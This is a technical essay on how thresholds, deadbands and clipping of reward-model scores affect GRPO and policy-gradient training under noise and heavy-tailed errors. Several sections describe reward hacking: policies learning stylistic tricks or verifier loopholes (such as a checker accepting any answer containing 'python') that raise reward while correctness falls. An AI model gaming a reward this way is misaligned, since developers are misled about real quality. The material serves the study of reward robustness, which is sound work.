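| 1 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 75% |

With the cut-off at the class mean, the deadband lowers the share of pairs of equally good answers that get opposite labels from 50% to 12.5%, but it makes half of the good answers neutral. It also raises the share of pairs whose labels differ at all from 50% to 62.5%, though these labels usually differ by one level instead of two. With the cut-off in the right place, the deadband only does harm, because the threshold alone would label every answer correctly and the deadband makes a quarter of them neutral. A deadband is therefore most useful to a developer who doesn't know where the classes divide.

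A median threshold is likely to fall near the worst position, the class mean, when a policy has learned to answer a prompt well, because all its answers may then belong to the same class. In a group of eight equally good answers, a median threshold gives two answers picked at random opposite labels 57% of the time. On a benchmark with several right answers per prompt, the median threshold that Viswanathan and colleagues tested raised a Skywork model's specificity from 42.4% to 60.4% but lowered its discriminative ability from 99.2% to 67.6%. Their own method instead clusters similar scores, so it can leave a whole group undivided.

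More classes require more thresholds. If good, fair and bad answers are equally common, a single threshold between fair and bad leaves good and fair answers tied, so it separates only two-thirds of the unequal pairs even without noise.

### What coarse scores lose under independent noise

Because GRPO normalizes scores within each group, the average advantage of good answers in a large group exceeds that of bad answers by

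(mean score of good answers − mean score of bad answers) / standard deviation of all scores.

A larger ratio means more of the update reflects quality. Suppose good and bad answers are equally common, with mean scores of 1 and 0, and each score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The raw scores then have a variance of 1.25, with 1 from the noise and 0.25 from the difference between good and bad answers, so the ratio is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

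A threshold at 0.5 passes 69% of the good answers and 31% of the bad ones. The difference between these rates is 0.38 and the standard deviation of the labels is 0.5, so the ratio of difference to standard deviation is 0.77. A deadband from 0 to 1 gives +1 to 50% of the good answers and −1 to 16% of them, with the shares reversed for bad answers. The mean labels are 0.34 for good answers and −0.34 for bad ones, a difference of 0.68. The standard deviation is 0.81, so the ratio is 0.84.

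Training would need about 13% more answers with the deadband, and 36% more with the threshold, to average the noise down to the level it reaches with raw scores. A wider deadband is not always better. One from −1 to 2 makes so many answers neutral that its ratio is 0.64, lower than the threshold's.

Statisticians have studied the same loss in data analysis, where researchers often split a continuous variable into high and low. Gelman and Park (2008), in *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, calculate how precisely a regression slope can be estimated after such a split. For a normally distributed variable, two levels keep 63% of the efficiency of the full data. Three levels keep 81% if the middle 46% of the data is neutral, so the neutral band recovers about half of the loss. *Checking assumptions*, an article on sex and gender in health research, similarly reports that splitting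 at the median is equivalent to discarding 36% of the data, and that the loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the mean.

Processing a score cannot add information about the answer's quality, a result known as the data processing inequality. This does not imply that the raw score is always the best input for an update proportional to the score, but in this example processing it can gain almost nothing. The best possible function of the score, thresholds and deadbands included, is the probability that the answer is good given its score, and its ratio is 0.90.

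Outliers change the comparison. Suppose that 1% of the scores have noise with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1:

| Rule | Ratio with normal noise | Ratio with 1% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Clipping below −2 and above 3 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Deadband from 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

All three rules limit the effect of an outlier, and clipping loses the least information in doing so. If training works much better with coarse scores than with raw scores, either the raw scores contain outliers that clipping could also have handled, or the errors are not independent noise and the policy can learn them.

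### Errors that a policy can learn

Viswanathan and colleagues have the second explanation in mind and assume that the error is easier to learn than quality. In their bounded model, moving from the lowest to the highest error within a class raises the raw score as much as moving up one quality class. A policy that finds the stylistic improvement first will devote its updates to it.

In the bounded model this problem is temporary, because every good answer still scores above every bad one. The Wimbledon scores do not fit that assumption, since one wrong answer outscored a right one. When errors can be that large, a threshold can remove the incentive to improve.

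Suppose bad answers score 0, good answers score 1, and a stylistic trick adds h to the score of any answer, with no other error. With raw scores, the trick always increases the reward, but a good answer with the trick still scores 1 more than a bad answer with it. With a threshold at 0.5, a trick that adds 0.4 doesn't change the reward, because bad answers rise only to 0.4 and good answers pass anyway. A trick that adds 0.6 lifts bad answers over the threshold. Bad answers with the trick then get the same reward as good answers, so the reward gives a policy that has learned the trick no further signal to improve.

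A deadband from 0.25 to 0.75 preserves some of the incentive to give good answers, because a bad answer with a trick that adds 0.6 to its score is neutral, while a good answer gets +1. If the trick adds 0.8, the deadband fails in the same way as the threshold. Coarse scores can protect training from small learnable errors, but they can make the effect of large ones worse than raw scores would.

### Heavy-tailed errors and bounded scores

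Outliers that a policy can learn to produce are more dangerous than independent outliers, which slow training down. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a score U = V + X, where V is the true quality and X is the error. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. Student's t-distribution is heavy-tailed and the normal distribution is not.

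If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, the paper proves, some policy has an average score as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs this policy by choosing a very high score t and making answers above it more common, until their total probability is c/t. Each of them scores more than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

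(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(X > t)].

Suppose P(X > t) is t⁻³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, 1% of the policy's answers are extreme and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 100,000, only 0.01% are extreme and the divergence falls to 0.0024, but the average score still rises by at least 10. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 50. A KL penalty that easily prevents this rise when scores are normally distributed therefore hardly affects it when they are heavy-tailed. If the extreme scores come from the error, the policy's answers may be no better than the starting model's.

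Bounding the score of each answer removes this shortcut. If scores lie between −1 and 1, a policy with a KL divergence of K from its starting model can change the average score by at most √(2K), which is 0.07 for K = 0.0024. Clipping, a threshold and a three-level deadband all bound scores, but a deadband that leaves scores outside the band unchanged does not.

Bounding the reward for a policy's average score is not enough to stop the policy from relying on rare, extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues consider training that sets such a bound while still penalizing KL divergence. Once raising the average adds almost no reward, the policy can gain only by reducing its KL divergence, and rare answers with extreme scores keep the average high with the least divergence.

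A threshold can also be too high. The paper proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, answers that pass a very high threshold are no better on average than answers overall. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of passing answers instead rises without limit as the threshold increases. The table shows the average quality of passing answers when quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

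| Cut-off | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Heavy-tailed error (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, raising the cut-off from 0 to 2 improves the selected answers, but raising it to 10 makes them worse than at 0, because most scores that high result from error. Making the threshold stricter could therefore lower the quality of the answers a developer selects.

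Bounding the score has a drawback when extreme values are real. Profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains and losses into account. For such tasks, a stronger penalty may be better than a bounded score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a very rare answer common more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 11.5 to 16.1 as t goes from 1,000 to 100,000, while the KL divergence falls towards zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average reward stays finite when such a divergence has a fixed limit.

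It is less clear that language reward models have heavy-tailed scores. Kwa and colleagues tested two models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, but its results on random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for unusually high-scoring token sequences, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised a policy's average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They conclude that the scores are consistent with light tails, though a better search might find more extreme scores.

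*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reaches a similar result for a newer Skywork reward model on competition mathematics. The top 20% of scores closely fitted a normal curve, even though the rest of the distribution was skewed and had several peaks. Both results depend on fitting a few extreme values, and *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check how much their estimates changed with the cut-off for "extreme". A sample from the starting model is also weak evidence about answers that the policy will learn to write later.

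When extreme scores do harm, the effect of bounding them depends on the kind of bound. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of limiting the score when training a small Gemma model with PPO. With scores clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean, the policy still learned to exploit the reward model and ended with a 0% win rate against its starting model. With a smooth S-shaped function of the difference between the answer's score and a reference answer's score, the final win rate was 70.8%. This may be because the clipping limits rose along with the policy's scores, while the reference stayed fixed. A fixed ceiling on the score also reduced reward hacking.

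The S-shaped function helped less with GRPO, which, unlike PPO, does not train a second network to predict scores. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that much of the function's benefit comes from stabilizing that network.

### Light tails with dependent errors

Light tails can fail to prevent reward hacking when the error depends on quality, since the reassuring results assume that the two are independent. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet the answers with the highest scores are mediocre, because a large error on a common mediocre answer is more likely than exceptional quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence of this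 kind explains why earlier experiments found reward hacking even though the reward models they measured looked light-tailed.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, calculate the effect of dependence when quality and error are both normal. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, then answers that score above a high cut-off m have an average quality of about

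m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and no covariance, this is m/2. A positive covariance of 0.5 doesn't change it, because quality and error still vary equally. But when the error varies more than quality, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, this is −0.25m, so selecting for higher scores selects for worse answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi's theorem excludes this case by requiring quality to vary more than the error. They also prove that, for one heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where quality is low, selection drives quality to its minimum. If the error were independent of quality, selection would only bring quality back to its average.

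Dependence can also take the form of unequal spread. Viswanathan and colleagues assume that the error has the same variance in every class and acknowledge that this would probably not hold in practice. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study what happens if it does not. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose correct answers have a higher mean score than wrong ones but a smaller standard deviation. A few extra samples then help, but with many samples the highest score usually belongs to a wrong answer. The highest wrong score catches up at roughly

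N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this happens at about seven samples. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, it takes more than 250,000.

A low enough threshold prevents the decline. Suppose correct and wrong answers are equally common, and their scores have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 respectively. A threshold of 0.5 passes 69% of the correct answers and 37% of the wrong ones, so an answer picked at random from those that pass is correct 65% of the time, however many samples the model writes. At a threshold of 4, 26% of the answers that pass are correct.

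## Mathematical analysis of how training reacts to reward noise

The effect of reward noise depends on how training turns each score into an update. The plain policy gradient averages out independent noise, but GRPO's group normalization can make the same noise as large as a real difference in quality.

### Independent noise in the plain policy gradient

REINFORCE is the simple policy-gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build. It uses the raw score s(y) in place of the advantage and averages over K sampled answers:

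update = average of s(y) × ∇ log π(y).

Suppose each score is the true quality plus rescoring noise ε, which has a mean of zero and does not depend on the answer. The average of ε × ∇ log π is then the average of ε times the average of ∇ log π, which is zero. The expected update is therefore the same as with noise-free scores. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove this for tasks with any fixed number of steps and bound the variance that the noise adds. For an answer that gets one score at the end, the bound is

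added variance ≤ σ²W² / K,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and W² is the average squared length of ∇ log π.

Suppose a policy chooses between a good answer worth 1 and a bad answer worth 0, each with probability one half. If its only parameter is the log-odds of the good answer, ∇ log π is 0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the bad one, so the expected update is 0.25. Without noise, the update from a single sampled answer has a variance of 0.0625. Reward noise with a standard deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to that variance, so training needs five times as many answers to estimate the update equally well, but the expected update still has the right sign.

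Timor and colleagues also ask whether to spend a fixed budget on many noisy scores or fewer accurate ones. Their criterion is to minimize the cost of scoring an answer times the variance of the noise. Averaging n scores of the same answer multiplies the cost by n and divides the variance by n, so the product stays the same. Scoring 100 answers four times each leaves as much rescoring noise in the update as scoring 400 answers once each. Using 400 answers also reduces sampling variance, but the policy has to generate the extra answers.

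Timor and colleagues show that fixed error adds the gradient of the policy's average error to the expected update, and sampling more answers does not remove this term. If the reward model adds 5 to every answer's score, the term is zero because the policy cannot change its average error. If it adds 0.4 to the bad answer's score alone, the expected update in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.15. If it adds 1.5 instead, the update becomes −0.125, so training favors the bad answer.

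Applying a threshold to a score with independent noise changes the goal of training from raising quality to raising the chance of passing. The update is an unbiased estimate for this new goal. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, an answer of quality q passes a threshold τ with probability Φ((q − τ)/σ). With τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, answers of quality 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 pass 69%, 98% and almost 100% of the time. Improving an answer from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore raises its chance of passing by 29 percentage points, while improving it from 0.9 to 1.2 raises it by only 2.

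### How group normalization enlarges small differences

Suppose four answers to a prompt score 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00. Their mean is 2.00 and their standard deviation is 0.0071, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2 would produce the same advantages. A deadband that treats differences of up to 0.05 as ties makes all four advantages zero.

The deadband has to come before dividing by the standard deviation, because afterwards a difference of 0.01 and a difference of 1 can both become an advantage of 1.41. Training programs usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.0001 hardly changes the result. A constant of 0.05 would reduce the advantages from the 0.01 difference to about ±0.18, which works like a soft deadband.

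Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain the problem by splitting the variance of a group's scores into a part from quality, Var(f), and a part from noise, τ². After normalization, every group has the same total variance, and noise makes up a share of

τ² / (Var(f) + τ²).

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 makes up 4% of the score variance on a prompt where answer quality has a standard deviation of 1, but 94% on a prompt where quality has a standard deviation of only 0.05. GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its scores, so it weights the two groups equally, and about half of their combined squared advantage is noise. If training only subtracted the mean, the second group would contribute about 24 times less squared advantage than the first, and the noise share would be 7%.

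Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing the division. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts using scores from an ordinary reward model, and GPT-4o judged the results. Two of their three rewards multiplied an answer's quality by a measure of how much it differed from the others in its group.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, with and without division | Creative writing win rate, with and without division |
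|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7%, 52.6% | 61.1%, 68.1% |
| Quality × unusual word sequences | 48.5%, 53.8% | 65.3%, 71.9% |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6%, 55.2% | 69.7%, 68.8% |

Removing the division helped in five of the six comparisons. The creative writing results are uncertain by about ±4 points, and each row compares single training runs. Removing the division also changes the size of the updates and the weight of each prompt, so noise may not explain the whole gain. But on competition mathematics, where a program marks each answer 0 or 1 without random error, the division made little difference, as expected if noise explains the gain. The same amplification motivated Pref-GRPO, an image-generation method covered in the next sections.

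### Binary and fractional rewards

Normalization is safer with binary rewards because their standard deviation cannot be very small unless it is zero. If m of 8 answers get 1 and the rest get 0, the standard deviation, computed with a divisor of 7, is √(m(8 − m)/56). For untied groups, it ranges from 0.354 when one answer passes to 0.535 when four do, so the amount by which normalization scales rewards varies by at most a factor of 1.51 between these groups.

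In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derive this bound and show that no such bound holds for fractional rewards. They trained language models to recommend films, books and music from Reddit threads in which several people had answered the same request. The existing method, Rank-GRPO, picked one of these people at random and rewarded a title if that person had named it. In their main film dataset, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages. Averaging the reward over everyone who replied removes this noise but makes the reward fractional.

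Suppose 40 people replied and only one named a title that appears in one of the eight generated lists. At that position in the lists, one reward is 0.025 and seven are zero. After division, the advantages are 2.47 for the first list and −0.35 for the others. They would be the same if all 40 people had named the title, so the division has amplified one person's vote 40 times.

One run with this averaged reward, on Llama-3.2-3B, diverged after about 850 steps, when the KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47. Another run, on Qwen3.5-2B, trained normally, and its results over three random seeds were level with those of a binary reward that counted a title if anyone had named it. The runs also differed in their setup, since only the Qwen run had extra rewards and a token limit that kept the lists near 20 titles. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore describe the 40-fold amplification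 as a worst case.

A more controlled comparison varied how many people's replies went into the average. The scores are the percentage of the titles people had named that appeared in the model's top 20, on validation data:

| Replies averaged | Same divisor for all groups | Separate divisor for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| All | 24.9 | 23.7 |

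Each reduction in noise improved the result with a common divisor, but with group normalization the results stopped improving at four replies and then got worse. This experiment sampled requests in proportion to their number of replies, so it often drew the requests with the finest fractions. When training sampled every request equally, the average over all replies did well even with group normalization.

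Another solution is to normalize each person's 0/1 rewards first and then average the advantages. This raised Rank-GRPO's test result by 0.93 points, with similar gains for all three random seeds. When the averaging comes last, repeated binary judgments can reduce noise without creating tiny differences for the division to enlarge.

### True positives minus false positives

Binary labels contain errors of their own, and for these there is a simple condition that determines whether GRPO learns. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the probability that a good answer gets the label 1, and FPR, the false positive rate, the probability that a bad answer does. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that training improves the policy if

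J = TPR − FPR

is positive and makes it worse if J is negative.

To derive this, let p be the share of bad answers. The share of all answers with the label 1 is

m = (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR,

and the standard deviation of the labels is √(m(1 − m)). In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad answers is therefore J/√(m(1 − m)), the ratio from the previous section applied to binary labels.

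If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of a bad answer, ∇ log π is 1 − p for a bad answer and −p for a good one. The expected change in the log-odds is then −p(1 − p) times the gap. Since p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the log-odds,

dp/dt = −η × [p(1 − p)]² × J / √(m(1 − m)),

where η is the learning rate. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether bad answers become rarer.

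Rad and colleagues checked this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. A set of tests marked each program, and the researchers then flipped some of the marks at random. The starting model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. These are the averages over five runs per setting:

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
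| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of change matches the theory. The theory also predicts that every policy with J above zero will eventually reach the same accuracy. The runs ended after 1,410 steps with different accuracies, so they do not test that prediction.

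The two settings with J = 0.3 show that the kind of error also matters. With 12.8% good answers, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 when all errors are false negatives and 0.68 when all are false positives. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, the difference is smaller, 0.75 against 0.60, because false negatives leave many groups with no score of 1. When most answers are already good, false negatives instead slow training more than false positives do.

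Rad and colleagues estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the training time. This is right if half of the answers are bad and both kinds of error are equally common. If only 1% of the answers are bad, learning is slower than with perfect labels by a factor of 8.8 in a very large group and 2.6 in a group of eight. Noisy labels therefore slow learning most near the end of training, when few bad answers are left.

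A KL penalty weakens the effect of J but does not reverse it. In Rad and colleagues' model, the policy settles at a mixture of good and bad answers, with fewer bad answers than the starting model if J is positive and more if J is negative.

### How a threshold changes the condition

Raising the threshold rejects more bad answers, which lowers the false positive rate, but it also rejects more good ones. J increases as long as a bad answer is more likely than a good one to score just above the current threshold.

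In the next table, good answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and bad answers have a mean score of 0. In the last column, the bad answers' scores have a wider spread, as in Yano and colleagues' analysis of best-of-N sampling.

| Threshold | J, bad answers with standard deviation 1 | J, bad answers with standard deviation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
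| 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

J is positive for every threshold when the spreads are equal, but when they are unequal, a threshold above 3 makes J negative, so training on those labels would make the policy worse. This would happen very slowly, since almost no group would contain a passing answer.

The threshold with the largest J does not always give the fastest learning, because the gap also depends on √(m(1 − m)). When the classes have equal spreads and are equally common, the best threshold is 0.5. If only 5% of the answers are good, the best threshold is about 1.25 in a very large group and 0.7 in a group of eight. A threshold kept fixed throughout training therefore suits the policy less well as the policy improves.

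### Errors that change with the policy

Rad and colleagues assume in their derivation that all bad answers are equally likely to pass. If one kind of bad answer always passes, the policy can learn to write it, and correctness can fall even though J stays positive.

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and one kind of wrong answer. At first, 40% of the policy's answers are correct, 1% are wrong but accepted, and 59% are rejected. The false positive rate is 1/60 and J is 0.98. If training moves the policy to 30% correct answers, 69% accepted errors and 1% rejected answers, the average reward rises from 41% to 99% while correctness falls by 10 percentage points. J falls to 0.01 but is never negative. The verifier from the first section that accepted any answer containing the word "python" made this kind of error.

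Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens under the plain policy gradient. Let v_C, v_E and v_R be the directions in parameter space that make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are errors. That share grows if and only if

(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_R) + q × |v_E − v_C|² > 0.

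The first term is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones favors accepted errors even more. This could happen if correct answers tend to be longer than rejected ones and accepted errors are longer still. The second term is never negative and grows with q, so accepted errors can speed up their own spread. Correctness falls only if the shift toward accepted errors removes more correct answers than the overall rise in acceptance adds.

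Moya and colleagues also prove that the problem cannot be detected from the training record, because the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would be identical if every accepted answer were correct. Estimating J therefore requires separate correctness labels, as does estimating fixed error.

### How often noise reverses an advantage

With continuous scores, noise does harm when it gives an above-average answer a negative advantage or a below-average answer a positive one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens. Let Δ be the difference between an answer's true quality and its group's mean, and let each of the G scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Subtracting the group's mean score leaves noise with a standard deviation of σ√(1 − 1/G), so

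P(wrong sign) = Φ(−|Δ| / (σ√(1 − 1/G))).

Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not matter here, because it never changes a sign. The table shows the formula's results for groups of eight. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the noise, and the values in the last column are calculated for normally distributed quality.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong sign, answer one standard deviation from the mean | Wrong sign, average over all answers |
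|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 25% |
| 2 | 7% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 15% |

The average is higher because many answers lie close to the mean, where a little noise can reverse the sign of the advantage. These reversals do limited damage because the advantages are usually small. In a large group, an advantage of size a has the wrong sign with probability Φ(−a√SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. At an SNR of 1, this probability is 46% for an advantage of 0.1 and 16% for an advantage of 1. A deadband that ignored advantages between −0.5 and 0.5 would drop 38% of the answers but only 3% of the total squared advantage, so it would hardly change the update.

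If all the answers are equally good, the ratio is zero and each advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. Only a deadband applied to the scores before normalization can keep such a group out of the update.

The formula also depends on an accurate estimate of σ. Zheng and colleagues had judge models score travel plans for groups of two to eight people, then rewrote each plan without changing its content. At temperature 0, Gemini-3-Flash gave the same text the same score every time, so a developer who measured noise by rescoring the same text would have estimated it as zero. But its scores for good eight-person plans varied across rewritten versions with a standard deviation of 1.2 on a ten-point scale. In one case, changing the order in which a plan discussed the travelers raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5.

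### Tied groups and low reward variance

Coarse scores also have a drawback. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, all advantages are zero and the group adds nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty, even though generating the answers took computing time. When each answer passes independently with probability m, all answers in a group of eight get the same label with probability m⁸ + (1 − m)⁸. This is less than 1% when m is 0.5, but 43% when m is 0.9 or 0.1, and 92% when m is 0.99.

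Rewards that are nearly equal can also slow learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives a policy's answers scores with low variance, training raises the reward slowly, however accurate the reward model is. This is because the length of the plain policy gradient is at most the standard deviation of the rewards times W. A reward model that gives bad and good answers 0 and 0.01 ranks them as accurately as one that gives them 0 and 1, but its gradient is 100 times smaller. Razin and colleagues also find that a reward model can work well for one language model and poorly for another, because the variance depends on which answers a policy writes.

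GRPO's division cancels this difference in scale, so both reward models produce the same advantages within a group. The division therefore amplifies small but accurate differences as well as noise. Coarsening the scores turns the weak signal into a full one if a threshold lies between 0 and 0.01, and removes it if a deadband is wider than 0.01.

More variance is not always better, because only variance between answers of different quality can teach the policy to write better ones. Two reward models may both give a group's scores a variance of 1, but if quality accounts for 0.9 of that variance with the first model and 0.1 with the second, the scores' correlation with quality is 0.95 for the first and 0.32 for the second. A deadband that turns a group of equally good answers into a tie therefore removes no useful signal.

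The recommendation experiments support this. In Rank-GRPO, 55% of the comparisons between lists were tied in reward. Li, Jiang and colleagues tried dynamic sampling, a technique from the training method DAPO that generates extra groups and favors those whose rewards differ. Almost every group used for training then had some variance in reward, but each step took about three times as long, and the 2-billion-parameter model's test result improved by only 0.23 points, which could be chance. The remaining differences depended mostly on whose reply the program had drawn. Averaging the advantages over all replies removed that noise and improved the result by four times as much. It also left fewer comparisons tied, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of less noise from that of fewer ties.

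A deadband discards some useful information when answers differ slightly in quality. Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.02 and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One comparison of raw scores favors the better answer only 56% of the time, but the average of 400 comparisons does so 99.8% of the time. With the deadband of ±0.28 calculated earlier for this amount of noise, the better answer still wins by more than 0.28 more often than the worse one does, but training needs almost four times as many comparisons to detect the difference equally well. If the 0.02 comes from a fixed error instead, such as a bonus for a favored word, the deadband helps, because the policy needs almost four times as many comparisons to learn the error.

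## Experiments with clipped game scores and binary feedback

Coarse rewards were in use before RLHF. The program that popularized deep reinforcement learning learned to play video games from rewards with only three levels, and several methods for fine-tuning language models need only the labels "good" and "bad". Neither choice was originally made to handle noise, since game scores contain none and binary labels are popular mainly because they are cheap to collect. The experiments are still useful because they compare training with and without information about the size of the reward.

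### Three reward levels in Atari games

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learned to play seven Atari games from screen pixels. The natural reward in these games is the change in score after each action. During training, Mnih and colleagues replaced every increase with +1 and every decrease with −1, and left zeros unchanged. DQN outperformed earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

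The network estimates Q(s, a), the discounted total of future rewards after action a in situation s. Training reduces the squared error

[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]²,

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Larger game scores mean larger errors and therefore larger updates. The effect is stronger in the lower layers of the network, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out. Updates there are proportional to the error times the weights of the last layer, and both grow with the scores. Scores that are 100 times as large therefore make these updates 10,000 times as large, so a learning rate that works for one game can be useless for another. With rewards of −1, 0 and +1, one learning rate worked for all seven games.

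Clipping rewards to three levels also changed the goal from scoring as much as possible to scoring as often as possible. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost up to 1,600. Eating ten pellets adds 250 points to the game score and 10 to the training reward, while eating a 1,600-point ghost adds only 1 to the training reward. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that this could hurt performance. It often did not, because counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many Atari games, as *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes.

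Researchers usually call DQN's original rule reward clipping, and later versions do clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1. The two rules give the same results for whole-number game scores, but not for a reward model's scores. Clipping leaves a score of 0.02 unchanged, while the original rule turns it into +1. The original rule also leaves rewards of exactly zero unchanged. These are common in games, but a reward model almost never produces them, so for its scores the rule becomes a threshold at zero.

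### Real game scores with rescaling

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from the real scores instead. They trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on 57 Atari games with clipping, without clipping, and without clipping but with a method called Pop-Art. Pop-Art keeps running estimates of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training targets and trains the network on

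(target − μ) / σ.

When the estimates change, Pop-Art adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions in real points stay the same. If σ rises from 10 to 100, for example, Pop-Art divides the last layer's weights by 10. It also limits outliers. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running estimates, no normalized target can exceed 100, however large the score.

GRPO's group normalization uses the same formula, but Pop-Art computes its estimates over a long stretch of play instead of one small group, so the reward for eating a pellet stays small compared with the reward for eating a ghost.

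Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of the updates in each game. Across 95% of the games, that size varied by a factor of more than a million without clipping, almost 10,000 with clipping and about 20 with Pop-Art. Clipping equalizes the size of individual rewards but not how often they occur, which may explain why so much variation remained with clipping.

Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%, the median difference was only 0.4 points, but the mean was 34 points because a few games improved greatly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on real scores learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, real scores led to worse play because the agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points but ends the level. The agent trained on clipped scores shot at anything that moved and scored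 more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues blame this partly on discounting, which made both agents ignore rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, a weakness that clipping happened to offset in this game.

Later methods could train on unclipped scores, but clipping remained competitive. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a single agent that played all 57 games. With Pop-Art, its median performance was 110% of human level with clipping and 101% without. A baseline without Pop-Art barely reached 60% with clipping and stayed near zero without it. *Return-based Scaling* reports a significantly higher mean score with clipping than with the alternatives it tested.

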